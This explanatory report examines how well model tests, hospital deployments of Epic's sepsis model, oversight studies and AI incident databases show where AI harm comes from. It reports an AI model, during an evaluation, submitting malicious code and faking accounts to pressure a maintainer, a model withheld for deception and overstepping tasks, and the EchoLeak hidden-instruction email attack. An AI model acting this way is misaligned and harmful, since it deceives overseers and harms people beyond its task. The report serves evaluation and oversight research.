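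A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). Nobody outside the test was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

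Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing in the test is real. This makes sense, since the model could presumably behave the same way at work if it wrongly decided that real people were simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence. A failed test should therefore change a deployer's opinion of a model more than a passed test.

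### From biology benchmarks to a real laboratory

Tests of capability have their own difficulty. A model that answers biology questions well may or may not help a person at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, checked this with a randomised trial of 153 people who had little laboratory experience. (LLM stands for large language model.)

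Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet-only group (6.6%).

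The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. At almost every intermediate step, more people in the AI group reached that step. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

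AI helped novices much more in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and often brought them close to or above expert level. The two studies used different tasks, so the size of the gap between their results is uncertain, but findings from the laboratory trial may help explain it. Models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

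A benchmark that exaggerates how much a model helps novices overstates the risk that they will use it to make bioweapons, which errs on the side of caution. The same exaggeration could lead an employer to expect too much of inexperienced staff who use AI to do skilled work. In both cases the score leaves out the user's skill, which an employer can improve by training.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, so it cannot show how much current models would help. A repeat might well find a larger effect. The more lasting lesson is that someone has to measure the help people receive, because benchmark scores alone were a poor guide to it.

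### Do scores predict incidents?

Deployers would most like to know whether models that score badly cause more incidents, which is a question of predictive validity. A direct study would record many models' scores before release, then count how often each caused harm in use. None of the results above comes from such a study. Gray Swan's rates show that models differ in 25 scenarios, and the biology trial compares people with and without AI rather than different models.

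Researchers would need to compare incident rates rather than counts, because popular models will generate more reports. Suppose one model is given 10 million tasks and has 100 reported incidents, while another is given 100,000 tasks and has 10. The first has ten times as many reports but a tenth of the incident rate. Calculating these rates would require usage figures, which developers and deployers hold. Researchers would also need to allow for deployers' precautions. If careful companies tend to buy the models with the best test scores, those models will have fewer incidents even if the scores measure nothing useful. If developers withhold the models that do worst in tests, those models will have no incident rate to compare.

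Even a perfect test of reward hacking in the narrow sense might reveal little about most of the trouble that users report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model has sorted into categories. Only 6.0% are labelled as reward hacking, while 43.4% concern overeagerness. These percentages are rough because nobody has verified the events that users describe. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than reward hacking in the narrow sense, since it includes crossing boundaries that the agent should respect.

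### Acting on a bad result

A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

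The tests produced information that an examination of OpenAI's procedures could not have. But if the company had released the model on schedule, the tests would have reduced the risk to the public only through any precautions they prompted. The protection depended on a standard that the model could fail and on managers willing to give up a launch date. An assessor could look for both at any developer, along with past cases in which a bad result did not stop a release.

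Such cases are harder to see from outside because companies have little reason to publicise them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* studied how companies respond to outside evaluations, but had to rely on publicly available evidence. One well-publicised cancellation shows that a developer can act on its tests, but not how often developers do. Shelving a public release also doesn't necessarily stop a company's own staff from using the model.

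Deployers have to make similar decisions with less information. An insurer that learns that its chosen model has a high cheating rate can buy another one, remove the agent's permission to delete files, or have staff check its work. If it launches without changing anything, the test has not made its customers safer.

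## The same model in different organisations

Gray Swan's tests keep the tasks the same and change the model. To find out what the organisation contributes, researchers can instead compare sites that use the same model, much as surgical researchers compare hospitals' death rates after the same operation. If the results differ, the model alone cannot be the reason, but the cause may be differences in the people the sites serve rather than in the organisations.

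Hospitals are well suited to comparing organisations that use the same model, because they record what happens to each patient and hundreds of them use the same commercial software. One of the most studied examples is a model that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. It is a statistical model that produces a number and is much simpler than a chatbot, but a hospital using it still has to decide which outputs to act on, who should act, and how fast.

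### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic Systems, a US electronic health record software company, released the model in 2018. The model regularly recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Each hospital chooses its own threshold, as an Epic spokesperson pointed out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

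Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and got 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. At the same threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

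Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how the two groups defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, as the start of the illness. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

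University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The score may partly reflect what doctors already suspect. If so, the model would look more accurate in a hospital whose doctors order tests and antibiotics promptly, even though they would learn little from it.

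Measurements of the newer version of the model have similar problems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which covers 198,494 hospital visits, shows that the model's accuracy changes with the definition of sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same version scored 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. Comparing the model's accuracy at two hospitals therefore means little unless both use the same definition of sepsis and count the same way.

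### Nine hospitals, one model

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability*, applied one method to over 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in a single network between January 2020 and June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across the hospitals.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* favours differences between patients as the explanation. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very sick. The link with sepsis rates depends heavily on two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the model scored 0.54 and 0.56. It is much weaker among the other seven, where the model scored 0.60 at a hospital with a sepsis rate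 of 6.5% and 0.70 at one with a rate of 8.2%.

The study could hardly have shown that the organisation matters, because most of what a hospital does with a model doesn't affect the AUROC. The AUROC depends on how the model ranks patients, so a hospital that sets a foolish threshold or ignores every alert can have the same AUROC as one that does neither. The nine results are good evidence that a model's accuracy varies with the patients, but they can't show whether the hospitals also differed in how well they used it.

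The patients at a single hospital can also change over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a large jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and had fewer patients. Any hospital that had based its staffing on the earlier number of alerts would have had to revise its plans.

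### The newer version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

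| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

All four systems had retrained the model before they switched it on, so this comparison is between four closely related models rather than four uses of one fixed model. Results still varied considerably after the local retraining. Wong and colleagues again attributed much of the variation to differences between patients. Michigan and Oregon, which had the lowest AUROCs, contributed only specialist centres that treat more complicated cases, and the model seems to be better at detecting sepsis that is present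 on admission than sepsis that develops in hospital.

The organisation is responsible for setting the thresholds. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, and nothing on the screen would show that anything was wrong. Someone at Michigan has to know that the threshold needs checking against local records and have the time to check it.

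The last column also partly reflects the organisation. During a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. How quickly hospitals can do the test depends on their procedures, laboratories and number of patients. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. If those patients were counted as missed, the share of sepsis cases the model catches would fall from 60% at both hospitals to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of these patients were presumably so ill on arrival that no warning would have helped.

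The study also compares two versions of the model at the same hospitals. The old version kept running in the background, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. No hospital had to reorganise its staff to get this improvement. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients were healthier as a result.

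Even with the better model, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for the old version from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It estimated that 99.7% of the variation between sites came from real differences rather than chance. With more than 900,000 patients, however, there is hardly any chance variation, so almost any real difference would produce a high percentage. The pooled result is also not very independent of Lyons and colleagues, whose nine hospitals are among the 11 sites. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support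 tools show modest performance* that most of the research concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to check and adapt its models locally.

Patel and colleagues give an example of how much the meaning of an alert threshold can depend on the patients. Two studies at the University of Michigan used the old model with a threshold of 6 and found almost the same AUROC, yet 12% of alerts were correct in one and 8% in the other. Sepsis was rarer in the second study, at 4.9% of patients instead of 6.6%. In the first study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised a false alert for 17% of patients without sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, that makes about 218 correct alerts and 1,588 false ones, so 12% are correct. If only 490 of the 10,000 have sepsis, the same model produces 162 correct alerts and 1,617 false ones, and the share falls to 9%. The lower rate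 of sepsis can therefore explain most of the drop without any change in what the hospital does.

### What staff do with an alert

Differences in how staff respond are the most clearly organisational cause of variation, but the accuracy studies provide almost no evidence about them. Trials that measure treatment are more useful, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, includes two.

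In the first study, Scott and colleagues randomised the order in which sites switched on a visible warning of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. The share of patients who received the intended early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other. The warning also made no material difference to how soon patients received antibiotics or how many went into shock.

In the second, Gallo and colleagues studied a different Epic model, which predicts whether a patient is about to deteriorate. When a patient's score passed a threshold, a nurse and a doctor had to meet to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but had no meeting. The share who later needed a higher level of care was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold.

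The two studies suggest that an alert works when the hospital specifies who must respond to it, but they can't settle the matter because they also differ in their models, patients and outcomes. A randomised trial at MetroHealth, reported in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), points the same way. It assigned 598 emergency patients either to standard care or to standard care plus a sepsis flag and an automatic message to the department's pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and message and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the flag-and-message group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). Since every flagged patient's case also went to the pharmacist, the trial can't show how much effect the flag would have had by itself.

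Other hospitals have seen smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai trial in which an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, but this hospital was already much faster than MetroHealth.

Weaker studies can make staff response look more important than it is. MedTech Dive reported on an alert system at five hospitals, where doctors confirmed 38% of the alerts. Patients whose alerts doctors confirmed within three hours got antibiotics nearly two hours sooner than the other patients with alerts. But doctors probably confirm the obvious cases fastest, and they would have treated those quickly anyway.

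The model also limits what even a well-trained team can achieve. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the old version in two county emergency departments. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero hours.

### Catching the AI's mistakes

Staff who respond to sepsis alerts mostly have to cope with false alarms. In other jobs, the greater danger is that people believe an AI when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Most companies promise that a human will check the AI's work, so it matters a lot whether training, more time, a better interface or a second reviewer helps people catch its mistakes.

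An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows the size of the problem most clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than this fake one, which might make its users even less watchful, or might simply give them more reason to trust it.

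Professional experience therefore seems to help, though not enough. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger effect in simulated breast cancer cases, where radiologists at the higher of two training levels had 91% lower odds of automation bias. The analysis included only 20 trainees, so a larger study could easily produce a different figure.

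An employer can provide a course about AI more easily than ten years of clinical experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers randomly gave some of them suggestions with deliberate, clinically serious errors. NEJM Clinician reports that these physicians scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions, and that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The course did not make the physicians immune to the errors. It may still have helped, but the study cannot show whether it did because there was no untrained group for comparison.

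Better screens for checking an AI's work have been disappointing so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. The researchers then designed a screen that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. For an employer this could be worse than no change, since a confident reviewer may stop looking sooner. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

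The evidence on workload is less direct. The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check, so a reviewer with two minutes per case will presumably defer more than one with twenty. Experiments that varied the time per case or the number of cases would be more convincing, as would longer studies of people at work. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant, and concluded that interface design can improve some features of this work but not others. Eight people are too few to measure how many errors a change in the work would prevent.

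The closest test of adding a second reviewer is the meeting between nurse and doctor in Gallo's study, but it added a conversation as well as a second person. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists made a mistake 54.5% of the time. If two of them made mistakes independently, both would be wrong in about 30% of such cases. But if both see the same wrong suggestion, their mistakes are not independent, because it pushes them in the same direction. A hospital might do better if the second radiologist gave an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would take more of the radiologist's time, and a trial could show whether the benefit justified the extra time.

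Nearly all of this evidence comes from made-up cases in which the researchers knew the right answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and high-level theory, with little about how people oversee AI in their jobs. Volunteers may also be unusually alert because they know they are being studied, but they have less to lose from a mistake than a doctor with a real patient.

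### Software teams

Software companies have adopted AI widely, and DORA, a research programme at Google, runs the largest regular survey of how their teams work. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative data. It describes AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

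*DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI helps teams deliver more but often makes what they deliver less stable. Nathen Harvey, who leads the DORA programme, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge.

If AI is an amplifier, the gap between good and bad teams should be wider among heavy users of AI than among light users. The survey can show such a pattern, but it relies on people's reports about their own teams. A cheerful respondent may rate the team, the management and the AI tools all highly, which would look like amplification even if the tools had no effect. Unlike the hospital studies, the survey also does not hold the model fixed, because respondents use different models for different work. Google has a commercial interest because it sells AI coding tools, though a finding that AI does not help struggling teams is unlikely to help sell them.

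Company records would be better evidence. A researcher could follow the same teams before and after they adopt a particular model, and count how often their changes break something. Even then, the teams that adopt it early may already have been improving.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies randomly assigned organisational practices to many deployers of the same model. Scott and colleagues came closest, but they assigned the date each site switched on its alert, not how staff had to respond to it.

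Epic's sepsis model would be a good candidate for testing the same model in different organisations. By August 2025, according to Epic's figures in the study by Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. Researchers could recruit some of these hospitals, keep the version fixed and have each hospital set its alert threshold by the same rule. They would then randomly assign some hospitals to only display the alert and others to also require a nurse and a doctor to meet within, say, 15 minutes. With enough hospitals, random assignment would roughly balance the differences between their patients. The researchers would count deaths, delays, missed cases and unnecessary antibiotics, since a hospital can treat sepsis faster by treating everyone.

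Such a trial needs many hospitals more than it needs many patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are within a hospital. If *ρ* is 0.05, 20,000 sepsis patients from 40 hospitals provide as much information as about 770 patients with independent outcomes, and spreading them across 80 hospitals raises that to about 1,490.

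For the insurer's chatbot, the equivalent would be a trial across many companies that use one model. Serious mistakes might be too rare to compare, but the researchers could time how quickly each company reacts to the same planted wrong answers. They could then compare companies assigned to daily checks with companies that rely on complaints. The main difficulty would be recruitment, because a company that lets outsiders plant errors in its records is probably better run than most. The researchers would learn least about the companies that refused to take part.

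## What incident databases say about causes

Until somebody runs such a trial, researchers can study the causes of harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, is one of the largest public collections of AI incidents, and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Knowing whether most of these incidents came from flawed models or careless deployers would help assessors decide whether to concentrate on testing models or examining organisations. Researchers have tried to count causes, but their results depend heavily on the categories they use and on which incidents journalists write about.

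### How a news story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' account of one event, usually a paragraph of about 500 characters, and it can have many reports attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The AI must also pass a but-for test, meaning that without it the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. The AI need not be the only cause or the main one.

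Editors name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, whoever was harmed and the systems involved. They record allegations without investigating them. They count anyone who selected, operated or intentionally used the system as a deployer, which can include a hospital or a criminal who clones someone's voice. The number of incidents with a known deployer is therefore not the number of organisations that managed AI badly.

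None of these fields records the cause. Researchers add causes later using a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for applying them. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which marks each technical cause as known or possible. When they wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, and GMF covered 188 of them.

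### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's October 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) derived six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 incidents that the centre had already examined in depth. Those incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then tried the categories on 200 incidents chosen at random.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example from the database |
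|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users who made celebrities' cloned voices say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone attacks the AI itself | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The AI makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or is biased | A score for predicting reoffending that wrongly rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones |
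| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge does not catch or overrule the AI | Drivers who stop paying attention while software steers |
| Integration harm | The AI works as intended but does harm in that setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours at short notice |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not determine which. Outsiders rarely know whether a criminal abused an ordinary model or used one built for crime. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts add up to more than 200. Most incidents involved unintentional harm.

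"AI failure" describes what the machine did, not how it came to be in a position to do it, so the 89 incidents do not show that models are to blame for 45% of incidents. Hoffmann interprets them as a sign that people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably perform, which is a criticism of deployers too. Either the available tests are not good enough to find such flaws, or developers and deployers are not carrying them out properly.

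The 48 unresolved cases are nearly a quarter of the sample. Assessing the deployer would do little to prevent them, because the deployer is usually the person who wants to do harm.

### Does harm depend on capability?

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities" to date, and that how people design, test, deploy and govern AI matters more. If this is right, it is a strong argument for examining organisations.

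The evidence consists of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious harm. These cases show that a law covering only the models trained with the most computing power would leave out many victims. They do not establish a correlation between capability and harm, which would require a measure of each system's capability and, as with test scores, rates of harm rather than counts. The database contains no usage figures, and outsiders often do not know which model was involved.

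The earlier formula for expected harm helps to show what is missing. With one more term, it gives the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = tasks × rate of harmful actions × share the organisation fails to stop × share that somebody reports and an editor accepts

A researcher who knows only the number on the left cannot work out any of the four terms on the right. The most capable models might have few recorded incidents because they are safe, because few people had used them yet, or because their mistakes are harder to notice. The sample also predates the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026, so even a proper correlation might not hold for current models.

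The number on the left is not very reliable either. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care and the government resigned. The AIID counts this as one incident, as it does a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a monitor that groups news stories into events. It lists about 18,935 events, more than ten times as many as the AIID, partly because it includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone.

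### Counting causes by party

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) comes closest to counting causes by responsible party. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from a different collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository.

| Type of cause | Incidents | Share of the 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% |
| Human | 69 | 34% |
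| Technical | 25 | 12% |
| Developer | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |

Some incidents had more than one cause, and 15 had no information about the cause.

Researchers attributed almost five times as many incidents to organisations as to technical faults, but the organisational category includes companies that develop AI as well as those that deploy it. The most common cause in that category is a lack of consent or transparency, as when a social media company trains AI on people's profiles without asking them. A separate developer category covers only harmful functions that developers build in, such as undressing people in photographs. When the same researchers counted responsible parties instead of causes, AI developers and their partners were the largest group.

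The 58% is therefore good evidence that companies' decisions matter in privacy cases, but not that deployers matter more than developers. The figure also depends on the topic. A missing consent form is almost by definition an organisational failure, while a sample of car crashes would presumably contain far more technical faults. Even within privacy and ethics, the sample is incomplete because the researchers mostly relied on the repository's labels. When they checked 20 incidents without those labels, 12 were relevant. If those 20 were typical, the study left out roughly 250 relevant incidents, more than it included. The researchers thought the 12 showed similar patterns to the rest.

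MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code the AIID's incidents. It tags about half of them as intentional, while Hoffmann found that most were unintentional. The two analyses used data from different dates and different coding rules, so they could both be right. MIT reports that the model's labels match the experts' consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other. The tracker also classifies only 2% of incidents as happening before deployment, but this is weak evidence about causes, because a flaw from training usually harms nobody until someone uses the model.

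*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes its entire sample from the AI Incident Database as "publicly visible AI governance failures". This description more or less settles by definition whether the causes lie with the deploying organisation or the model.

Coders may also find organisational matters harder to judge. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI incidents, two coders labelled the same 300 items. At least one coder saw an intervention by courts or police in 53 items, and they agreed on 50. At least one saw a change to a company's board or oversight in 17 items, and they agreed on only 10. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that a court order is easier to recognise than a change in how a company supervises itself.

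### Who answers for the harm

The companies involved could settle some of these questions, but they seldom explain publicly what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. Only 48 had a report that editors had tagged as a response. About 97% of the tagged reports were reactions from other people or comments obtained by a journalist or regulator, rather than official responses from the developer or deployer. In the few official responses, companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learned.

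One organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of the 962 incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with responses, even though such an organisation has no one else to blame. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, each can blame the other. For example, when Epic's sepsis model (Incident 123 in the database) was criticised for its accuracy, a company spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

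Richards and colleagues use the database to study who accepts responsibility after something goes wrong. They do not claim that their figures represent AI harm in general. News reports are much better evidence of who accepts responsibility than of technical causes, but whether a company apologises does not establish whether it caused the harm.

### One incident, coded twice

Hoffmann describes an Arkansas programme that provided home care for people with disabilities. The state introduced an algorithm that set each person's hours of care from a health questionnaire. Many people lost a large part of their care although their health had not changed. A lawsuit eventually forced an inspection of the software, which showed that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the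 software's supplier had found the errors, despite continuing complaints.

A coder could record this either as a model error or as a deployer's decision to use an unfit tool:

| | Model error | Unfit tool |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The algorithm miscalculated hours for certain conditions | The agency let an inadequately checked algorithm set people's care |
| Best evidence | The inspection during the lawsuit | The complaints that did not lead anyone to the error |
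| Who could have prevented it | The supplier, by testing the software on patients with those conditions | The agency, by comparing the new hours with the previous year's before cutting anything |
| Obvious remedy | Correct the calculation | Run a trial first, and let people appeal to a human |

Both versions are accurate, and both pass the but-for test. People would have kept their hours if the software had been correct, or if the agency had checked it properly before relying on it. The same overlap made it impossible to divide expected harm neatly between model and organisation.

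The recorded cause therefore depends on the taxonomy. Hoffmann uses the case as an example of AI failure. GMF focuses on technical causes, so a coder using it would have to give one. A coder using the categories in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* could record both a malfunction and a lack of fail-safe measures, which counts as organisational, and could name the state as a responsible party.

Hoffmann's main example of failed human oversight is similar. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to take an English test for a UK visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They rejected more than half of the flagged tests and classed the rest as questionable, so they fully cleared none. The British government cancelled thousands of visas.

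In both cases, an organisation relied on faulty software and missed a warning that a manager could have seen in the totals. The clearest difference is that ETS had appointed reviewers, who then failed. If an organisation never appoints a reviewer, the resulting harm may be counted as an AI failure instead. A careful coder can record both the AI failure and the organisational one, but journalists are less likely to describe a check that did not exist.

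### What investigators need

To choose between such explanations, an investigator needs records that journalists rarely get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records needed for AI agents. Activity logs should contain the agent's instructions, the user's requests, whatever the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation should identify the exact version of the model and any recent changes. For a serious incident, investigators may need access to the system to recreate what happened. They also need to know which tools the agent had, what it could do with them and whether any failed.

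EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators miss without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the AI assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the email or block the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. The agent's written reasoning might help, although it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

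These records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. If a victim takes six months to find a lawyer, the developer could easily have deleted the log by then. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep records for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions, but this would reduce privacy.

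Their framework covers the agent better than the organisation around it. They borrow from a scheme for classifying aviation accidents, whose four levels include organisational influences and unsafe supervision. But their own three groups of causes are system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as unclear tasks or excessive permissions) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking an instruction). An investigator could use these to find that an agent had too much access without asking which manager approved it or why.

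*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes the organisational questions: whether the deployer ignored warnings from pre-launch tests, whether human oversight and escalation existed and worked, and whether the company's routines had made it normal to rely on AI too much. An investigator would look for answers in test reports, complaint records and meeting minutes, which are even less likely than activity logs to appear in a newspaper.

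### Incidents that never reach the database

The press favours surprising and controversial stories. Richards and colleagues add that people submit only a very small fraction of reported incidents to the AIID, and almost all reports are in English. Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too few cases of integration harm because they are less spectacular than misuse. If so, the database makes deployers look better than they are, since integration harm results from putting a working system in the wrong place.

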